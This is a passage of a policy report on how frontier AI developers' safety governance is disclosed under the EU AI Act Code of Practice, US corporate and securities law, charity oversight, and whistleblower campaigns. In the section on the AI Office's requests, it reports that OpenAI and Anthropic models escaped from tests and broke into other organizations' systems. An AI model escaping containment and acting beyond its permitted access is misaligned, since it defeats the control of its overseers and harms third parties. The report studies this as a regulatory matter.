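This is closer to a record of a safety decision than anything California, New York or Illinois requires. If a company's safety committee recommended a delay and the chief executive launched the model anyway, a report that left out the recommendation would hardly describe how the company made the decision. But the Code doesn't expressly require signatories to record disagreement, and a company could try to satisfy it with a sentence about "senior leadership, advised by the safety team". The AI Office could then send the company questions, a power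 the public doesn't have.

A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the account of the decision, even if the launch was rushed.

A company that cancels a model before launch never has to write a Model Report for it, or a transparency report in California. Signatories must still record the "key decisions" in their risk management and provide them if the AI Office asks. The office could in principle use this to find out who decided to shelve OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, but only if the Act covers models that never reached the market, which is disputed, as described below.

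### Who has to be responsible for what

The Code's eighth commitment is entirely about governance. Signatories must define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" and allocate four of them in particular. The Code then describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
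|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the business that creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including by carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does *not* also run research or products |
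| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate |

Banks have long used similar arrangements, in which the people who take a risk are responsible for it, other people check on them, and auditors report on both to the board. A company can choose a different structure, but it must then persuade the AI Office without the benefit of the presumption. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler versions, such as one director instead of an oversight committee.

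Management must oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". A company that shows its safety committee only a two-page summary on the morning of a launch would have trouble meeting that last standard. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists example signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, but these are not separate duties.

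A company can satisfy all of this without giving its oversight committee the power to stop a launch. The Code doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the committee's members. It also doesn't define "independent" for oversight bodies, although it defines the term carefully for outside evaluators. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee attends the for-profit corporation's board only as an observer. If that corporation is the company with duties under the Act, the committee is probably not a committee of its board, and OpenAI would have to present it as a suitable independent body. OpenAI could probably do so, but the Code provides no test for whether the committee qualifies. A panel of officers who answer to the chief executive, like the one at G42, would have a much weaker case.

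### Independent external evaluation

Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks, and justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report. In California, a developer can simply report that it used no outside evaluators.

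An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A strict reading might rule out a firm that earns most of its income from one developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on this question. The Model Report must include any reports these evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

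These evaluators test models, so they may learn a lot about a model's ability to plan a cyberattack without learning who in the company reads their report. The Code mentions outside assurance about a company's risk *management* only with the qualifier "as appropriate". A campaign for an independent audit of a safety committee is therefore asking for something the EU doesn't clearly require either.

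After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and publish the criteria for choosing them. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is one of the few ways the Code can bring the public new information that the company didn't write itself.

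### Who reads each document

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of approval | A summary, under the condition below |
| Model Report | The full text by launch, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, under the condition below |
| Yearly assessment of the framework | Nothing unless it asks | Nothing |
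| Records of key safety decisions | Nothing unless it asks | Nothing |
| Serious incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Copies with the Model Report, where confidentiality allows | Whatever the evaluators publish |

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summarized versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full text and that a public summary would not reduce risk. Critics could reply that outside researchers can't find mistakes in an assessment they can't read, and that the Code requires every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and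 reduce systemic risk. That reply is persuasive for a model's test results, but it is harder to show that publishing a committee's membership is *necessary* to reduce the risk of a biological attack, even if it would help.

When a company does publish, it can remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require the company to mark or justify what it removed. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain how the company decided to launch. The Code sets no minimum content for the summary of a framework. A company could therefore comply with Measure 10.2 by publishing both summaries without mentioning governance.

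The AI Office can't fill the gap in public disclosure by publishing what it holds. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, information obtained under that article is covered by Article 78, the Act's confidentiality clause, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information, among other things. Article 55 has the same rule, and the Code repeats it for everything that signatories send. EU residents can request documents from the Commission under the general law on public access, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a full Model Report would probably fail.

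These rules restrict officials, not the company that wrote the document. The Code lists "a publicly accessible link" as one way to give the AI Office a Model Report. A developer that refuses to publish its own report can cite trade secrets or security, but it can't claim that Article 78 forbids publication.

### Whether the EU demands more than California and shows less

The EU requires more governance detail from signatories than California does. Their frameworks must describe how responsibility is allocated, and their Model Reports must explain each decision to launch. That claim is weaker for companies that haven't signed, because Article 55 itself has no governance provisions.

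The EU also requires less publication than California does. A large frontier developer in California must post its whole framework and justify any redactions, whereas a signatory of the Code must publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary. The difference matters little to readers when a company is subject to both, because anyone can read the framework it posts to comply with California law. It matters more for a developer below California's revenue or computing thresholds, because the EU summary might be all that the law makes it disclose about its safety process.

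A company subject to both California and EU law could also write two frameworks, a cautiously vague one to publish in California and a specific one for the AI Office. A campaign could ask a developer whether its two frameworks differ, and ask it to publish the part of the European one on who is responsible for what. The developer couldn't object that this would be too much work to write, because the document already exists.

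### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Pleias, LINAGORA and Open Hippo. Many signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter doesn't yet apply to them.

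xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to prove in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For governance this makes no difference, because all the measures described above are in the chapter that xAI did sign.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Other prominent developers, including NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list of signatories, though this doesn't mean they refused to sign.

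A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act. Under Article 55, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It might present an international standard or its own risk-management system. It hasn't promised to set up an oversight committee, explain its launch decisions in a Model Report, or publish a summary. Campaigners can't accuse Meta of breaking the eighth commitment, but they can ask what Meta does instead and whether the Commission has accepted it.

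It is hard to tell which documents signatories have published in response to Measure 10.2. The Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but not their publications, and the Code doesn't require a company to label a document as its European summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had frameworks online before the Code existed, and California now requires large developers to post theirs, so a published framework is poor evidence that the Code had any effect. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks didn't include IBM or Mistral AI, both of which signed the Code. This doesn't prove a breach, since either company could argue that it had no model with systemic risk or that a summary wasn't necessary. Measure 10.2's condition for publishing is loose enough that an outsider can rarely show that a signatory has broken it.

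### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, evaluate them, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

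The office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models have systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, wrote that the requests focused on protection against security threats, independent external testing, and monitoring after launch. Those topics don't include who makes safety decisions, although the office has the power to ask about governance. The office has also opened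 a channel for whistleblowers and a tool for complaints.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company's answer to the last question could include information about governance, for instance that its safety committee now has to approve risky tests, but the answer would still be confidential.

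Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

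The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

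### Whether research and testing are exempt

The outcome of the investigations may depend on an exemption, because the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and another article of the Act excludes such work from its scope.

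Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He called it a stretch to argue that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act while a model was being tested, but that the Act would become enforceable if the model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission went further in a statement to Soares, saying that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing, because the Act regulates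 products and relies on concepts such as placing them on the market.

Scannell's reading of the exemption is plainer, at least for a model that never goes on sale. An escape can cause damage in the EU without amounting to placing a product on the market there. The Commission's argument is stronger for models that the company later sells, because a duty to assess a product's risks would achieve little if it excluded everything the developer learned while building it. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted something close to this when they signed the Code, which recognizes that signatories should manage risks during development "before and after" a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope, and a court would decide the question on the Act's wording.

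The outcome will also determine how much the AI Office can learn about governance inside these companies. If Scannell is right, a company could refuse to explain who approved a dangerous internal test, or who cancelled a model before its release, and the office could not compel it to answer. California's law contains little detail on governance, but it expressly covers the risks of models that a developer uses only internally.

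## What company, charity and securities law bring into the open

The AI laws make developers describe how they manage risk, but require them to disclose little about who controls the company. Most of what outsiders know about control comes from older laws on corporations, charities and the sale of shares. Because of those laws, anyone can now read the terms on which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and, since October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement.

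### What a Delaware charter has to contain

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. A corporation files its charter (the certificate of incorporation) with the state, and anyone can order a copy. If a company gives different voting rights to different classes of stock, the charter has to set them out. A company that creates a special share with the power to elect most of the board must therefore describe that share in a public document.

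Much else stays private. A corporation doesn't file its bylaws or any voting agreement among its stockholders with the state. A limited liability company (LLC) reveals even less, because it doesn't file its operating agreement, which contains nearly all its rules.

OpenAI's business was an LLC until 2025. Outsiders knew its operating agreement mainly from passages the company chose to quote, including one that put the duty to its mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that includes a former OpenAI employee and a corporate law professor, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a letter that the full agreement, with its list of the nonprofit's powers, was not public. Critics expected the restructuring that turned the LLC into a corporation to weaken the nonprofit. It also required OpenAI to put the nonprofit's special voting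 rights in a certificate of incorporation, which made the nonprofit's remaining powers easier to check.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In 2024 it began planning to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits objected. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but gave almost no details of how.

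On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a 13-page letter defending the new plan. In it they confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to fire the new company's directors, a point press reports had described as undecided. The state didn't release the letter. It became public because Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, forwarded it to a freelance journalist, who published the contents in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

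The main legal dispute was whether the power to fire directors amounts to control. Not For Private Gain argued that it doesn't. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly, through a company it wholly owned, and the mission came first by contract. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. If they put profit first, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty and might reach the same decision. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the new company would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". The critics were right about the legal duties, but directors who know the nonprofit can dismiss them have a good reason to listen to it.

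In October 2025 the two attorneys general allowed OpenAI's restructuring on conditions. The central condition, according to O'Brien, was that safety and security decisions must come before financial considerations, which answers part of the critics' objection. As an observer on the for-profit board, Zico Kolter can also see the information it receives about safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that Kolter's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. That is much clearer than OpenAI's own accounts of the committee's power, though it doesn't show whether the committee could stop a release in practice.

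### Class N and "safety and security decisions"

The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special share of Class N stock. This share gives the Foundation "almost complete control" over who sits on the company's board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). Aguilar and Bracy don't describe the exception behind "almost", so anyone who plans to rely on the Foundation's control would need to look for it in the articles.

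The Foundation also owns about 26% of the company through ordinary shares, which are separate from Class N. It could sell all of them to fund its charitable work and still control the board, which is good for the mission.

The share also carries sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The articles don't define that phrase, though it determines which decisions the Foundation controls. Approving the release of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is clearly a safety decision. But if the company wanted to cut the safety team's computing budget by a third, sell a model to a military customer, or launch a companion app for teenagers, the chief executive could call each of these a business decision, and the Foundation could answer that all three affect safety.

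The vague wording might help the Foundation, which can replace company directors who read the phrase too narrowly. But the Foundation's directors would have to challenge the company's directors, and when the restructuring closed they were nearly all the same people, so a lawsuit over the definition is unlikely. More probably, managers will decide in practice which questions reach the Safety and Security Committee, and nothing in the articles would show an outsider how they choose.

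### How attorneys general supervise a charity

A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so that job falls to state attorneys general. They can demand documents, question directors and go to court, and a charity that wants approval for a large transaction has to satisfy them first. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used these powers to obtain safety commitments that no AI statute required.

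Not For Private Gain explained that the attorneys general supervise the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, not the board of its public benefit corporation. Only a significant shareholder can sue the corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and the group found no reported case of one doing so since Delaware created this type of company more than a decade ago. The attorneys general can therefore oversee OpenAI's business decisions mostly through the Foundation, or through the promises OpenAI made in October 2025. Their oversight will be limited if the Foundation's power over "safety and security decisions" turns out to be narrow.

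The public sees only what the attorneys general decide to release. Aguilar and Bracy, both members of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, write that California's attorney general answered a public records request by confirming "an ongoing investigation into OpenAI". They report no documents from the request and don't say what the investigation is about. California's records law lets the attorney general withhold investigative files, so the open investigation gives the office grounds to refuse the request. The confirmation also means that the state's scrutiny of OpenAI did not end when it approved the restructuring, and that a campaign can send its evidence to an office that is already investigating.

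Charities also file an annual return, Form 990, with the federal tax authority, and anyone can request a copy. In it, a charity reports how many voting board members are independent, whether it significantly changed its governing documents, and whether it has a whistleblower policy. With extensions, a charity can file more than ten months after its financial year ends. The OpenAI Foundation's return will show who governed it last year, but not what its safety committee did about a particular model.

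### Anthropic's Trust before the company's stock market filing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity and files no such return. Anthropic set it up in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a growing say over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Lawyers who worked on the arrangement explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the number of directors the trustees elect would rise over time.

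Neither account included the trust agreement. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but nobody outside the company knew how large the supermajority had to be. The provision would hardly matter if the threshold were 95%, but at two-thirds, a handful of large investors might be able to abolish the Trust if it did something they disliked.

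Three years later, the certificate of incorporation had answered some questions but not that one. On October 7, 2026, a pseudonymous writer pieced together the board's structure from it in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected two directors (Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with preferred stock elected one, and the Trust elected four.

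One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May, which left the board with three directors the Trust had chosen and three it hadn't. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. For those five months, the Trust was entitled to a majority but didn't have one. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and no outsider knows why they didn't.

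The certificate also requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This is weaker than a veto, because trustees who object have to act through the directors they elected, who must agree in time. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the Trust could block important decisions. The article may have been referring to a stronger power, but the Trust's terms were still secret when it came out on October 22. loops found references in the certificate to a "Voting Agreement", which was also secret and might bind the Trust in choosing directors.

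### What the S-1 disclosed about Anthropic

Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement, because it wanted to sell shares. A company that offers stock to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The statement must disclose the facts a reasonable investor would consider important, and buyers can sue if it omits or misstates one. The company must also attach its charter, bylaws and material contracts as exhibits. The SEC's staff check whether the disclosure is complete, but don't judge the quality of the company's governance.

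Anthropic began this process by submitting a confidential draft on June 1, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and the filing became public nearly five months later. The most important news in it had already leaked at the end of September, when Reuters reporters who had seen a copy revealed that the seven co-founders would get 50.1% of the votes (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026)).

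According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. "Authorized" means that empty seats count. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that stockholders decide, including the election of the other directors, through a single Class F share held by an LLC they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning that people who buy the Class A shares on offer "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

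Lichtenberg also explained that the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, and that it disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust's Class T share has no end date. After the founders' share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so that nobody can replace the whole board in one year. The Trust's influence should therefore grow as the founders leave, unless someone changes the arrangement first.

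Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries a vote only on limited matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that they lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

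Outside investors, who critics in 2023 feared would overrule the Trust, will now have little say. The people who can overrule it work at Anthropic, and the Trust exists partly to check their leaders. The employees' vote may be a safeguard, since many of them joined because they cared about safety and the founders can't act without them. OpenAI's history gives a reason for doubt. When its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, about 90% of employees signed a letter supporting him, and he soon returned. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that one signatory later said employees had had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale. OpenAI's lawyers denied that money was the employees' only motive.

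| Question | Known before October 26, 2026 | Added by the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the directors? | The Trust, with four of seven seats | The Trust's share has no end date |
| Who elects the others? | Common and preferred stockholders | After the listing, the founders, with 50.1% of the votes |
| Who chooses the trustees? | The trustees themselves, according to Anthropic | The text of the trust agreement |
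| Who can overrule the Trust? | A supermajority of stockholders, of unknown size | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Which governing documents are public? | The certificate of incorporation | Also the bylaws, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement |

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and that trustees hold no equity in the company. The other trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Because trustees choose their successors, the company would find it hard to capture the Trust quickly, but no outsider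 can remove a trustee who stops paying attention. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

The filing also says that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, whose rules class it as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and KSL reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The Trust, which Anthropic presents as a check on management, has therefore also allowed a manager to help choose directors.

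### Exhibits, redactions and amendments

For someone studying governance, the 33 exhibits are more useful than the prospectus because they contain the rules themselves. Rijo lists five charter and bylaw documents (Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5) and the trust and founder agreements (99.1 and 99.2). The exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies, which do not appear in the Delaware certificate, that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. Rijo's inventory includes a stockholders' agreement but doesn't mention the Voting Agreement that the certificate referred to. Companies often end such agreements when they go public, so it may no longer matter, but a campaign could still ask whether it ever limited the Trust's choices.

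Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial contracts. The SEC's rule lets a company redact terms from a material contract if they are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. The company must mark each redaction, but unlike a developer redacting its framework under SB 53, it doesn't have to justify each one to the public. The redacted terms include the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of its funding. Those targets could matter for safety, because a company that must hit a revenue target to receive funding has a reason not to delay a launch.

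Companies amend their registration statements until the sale, so readers should use the latest version. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment left the governance structure unchanged but included the charter again. The amendment also added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on November 10, the company said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law brought out this safety finding within days because it could affect the business, but didn't require Anthropic to say which officer or committee had made it, or whether anyone had disagreed.

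A listed company must publish yearly and quarterly reports, and it generally has four business days to announce that a director has left or that it has amended its charter. If Anthropic weakened Class T in its charter after listing, the public would learn of it within a week. A change inside the Trust, such as a trustee's resignation, might not trigger the same duty.

Anthropic has promised to publish a yearly account of how it is serving its mission. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement on this at least every two years, but doesn't require it to publish the statement. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. A campaign could ask the trustees to use that commentary in the next edition to say how often they met and whether they had ever objected to anything.

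### Evidence from lawsuits

Lawsuits are the one route that can expose what people in a governance body said to each other. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company over its departure from its original charitable purpose, and OpenAI countersued. In such a case, the defendant must admit or deny each allegation in a public answer. Each side can also demand the other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath. Most of this material stays private until someone files it with the court or uses it at trial, and judges can seal commercially sensitive material.

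Even routine court filings are useful evidence. Not For Private Gain cited OpenAI's April 2025 answer to Musk's lawsuit to show that the nonprofit "wholly owns and controls" the company that managed OpenAI's business. A statement in a court filing is better evidence than one on a website, because the company's lawyers can face sanctions if it is false and the company will find it awkward to retract.

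Testimony revealed much more. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023. In a deposition that became public in late 2025, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. When it removed Altman, the board told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Outsiders thus learned two years late what the directors had read before making that decision. Sutskever was answering a hostile party's lawyers, which is a reason to treat the accusations with care, but the memo's existence is hard to doubt.

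Campaigns can't count on lawsuits to make these documents public. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with legal standing and a lot of money, and the plaintiff chooses which documents to seek. Musk owns a competitor, and he wanted evidence that OpenAI had betrayed its founders, not a record of how its safety committee handles releases. A settlement can also end a case before the most useful documents come out.

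### Companies and decisions that these laws miss

Investors, donors and litigants need different information from someone worried about a dangerous model. A buyer of Anthropic's stock needs to know that a trust can replace most of the board, since a new board might suddenly change the company's strategy. The buyer has little use for minutes showing that a safety committee asked for two more weeks of testing and management refused. Securities law would probably let the company keep such a dispute private unless it threatened revenue or reputation. The filings therefore reveal much more about who has the power to stop a launch than about whether anyone has tried.

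Most of these rules don't apply to private companies. A privately held Delaware developer has to file a certificate, but it can put its safety arrangements in a contract or internal policy that nobody outside the company sees. Anthropic kept its trust agreement private in this way for three years.

The gap is wider for a developer inside a large group. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which files with the SEC but has to disclose only what is important to its own investors. Alphabet's filings show who controls Alphabet, but they don't have to cover who at Google DeepMind can stop a model or how its internal safety bodies choose their members. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board but never published the members' names, and securities law gave nobody a right to them. xAI is in a similar position, because its parent, SpaceX, published a prospectus in June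 2026 to sell shares in the whole group, including its rocket and satellite businesses.

OpenAI may be the next to disclose more. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 and that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A public version should include the bylaws and the material agreements between the company and the Foundation. It might also explain "safety and security decisions" more fully, since investors will want to know what the Foundation can block. The SEC might require less disclosure by then. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition has urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full, write that the commission has proposed lighter disclosure for companies that list at higher valuations. They expected OpenAI to be worth as much as $1 trillion, which would make it one of the largest of those companies.

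## What campaigns ask developers to disclose

Since 2024, campaigners have mostly asked frontier developers to change how their companies are run. Fewer requests are for information, and most of those concern documents, such as a whistleblowing policy, or standing facts, such as who can overrule a safety committee. Campaigners have rarely asked about events, such as a time when someone overruled the committee.

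A company can usually hand over a document the same day, because it already exists. For a standing fact, someone may have to work out the answer and write it down, and the answer may embarrass the company if nobody inside had settled the question. Events show whether a governance body uses its powers, and companies guard information about them most closely. Changing governance is separate from disclosing it, because a company can do either without the other.

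| What campaigners want | Examples |
|---|---|
| A document | OpenAI's operating agreement; developers' whistleblowing policies; safety frameworks from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral |
| A standing fact | Whether the OpenAI nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest; which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment |
| An event | How many whistleblower reports a company received and what it did about them; notice to the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold |
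| A change in governance | Keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control; ending its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group; an anonymous way for staff to reach regulators |
| No specific action | The November 2026 statement on Anthropic |

### Letting employees speak

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter to AI companies. Six of them, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the companies knew a lot about the risks of their systems and had only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

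- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits;
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
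- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

A company could honor all four commitments without publishing anything itself, so these are requests for a change in governance. But honoring them would make outsiders more likely to learn about events inside the company, because an employee who saw managers ignore a safety committee could report it without risking their equity.

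OpenAI had already acted on the first commitment before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused the change. The company's exit agreements had restricted criticism by departing staff, but when the letter was published OpenAI said it had reversed that policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, which summarizes a critic's case against Anthropic, attributes the change to public criticism of OpenAI for the same practice. The open letter from OpenAI employees had appeared a month earlier and was part of that criticism, so it plausibly contributed to the change. Senator Warren and Representative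 Trahan also cited it when they wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's conduct.

Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

The Future of Life Institute has since scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each out of 10. Several of the criteria match what the employees wanted. On exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, Anthropic and Google got 9, OpenAI got 7 and the other six companies got 0. On protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, Google got 10, OpenAI got 5 and the other seven, including Anthropic, got 0.

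OpenAI told the institute that it fully protected disclosures to outsiders, which in the question included journalists. But it added a note that its policy "specifically protects" disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. An OpenAI employee would therefore be unwise to assume that the policy protects disclosures to a reporter.

### Publishing whistleblowing policies

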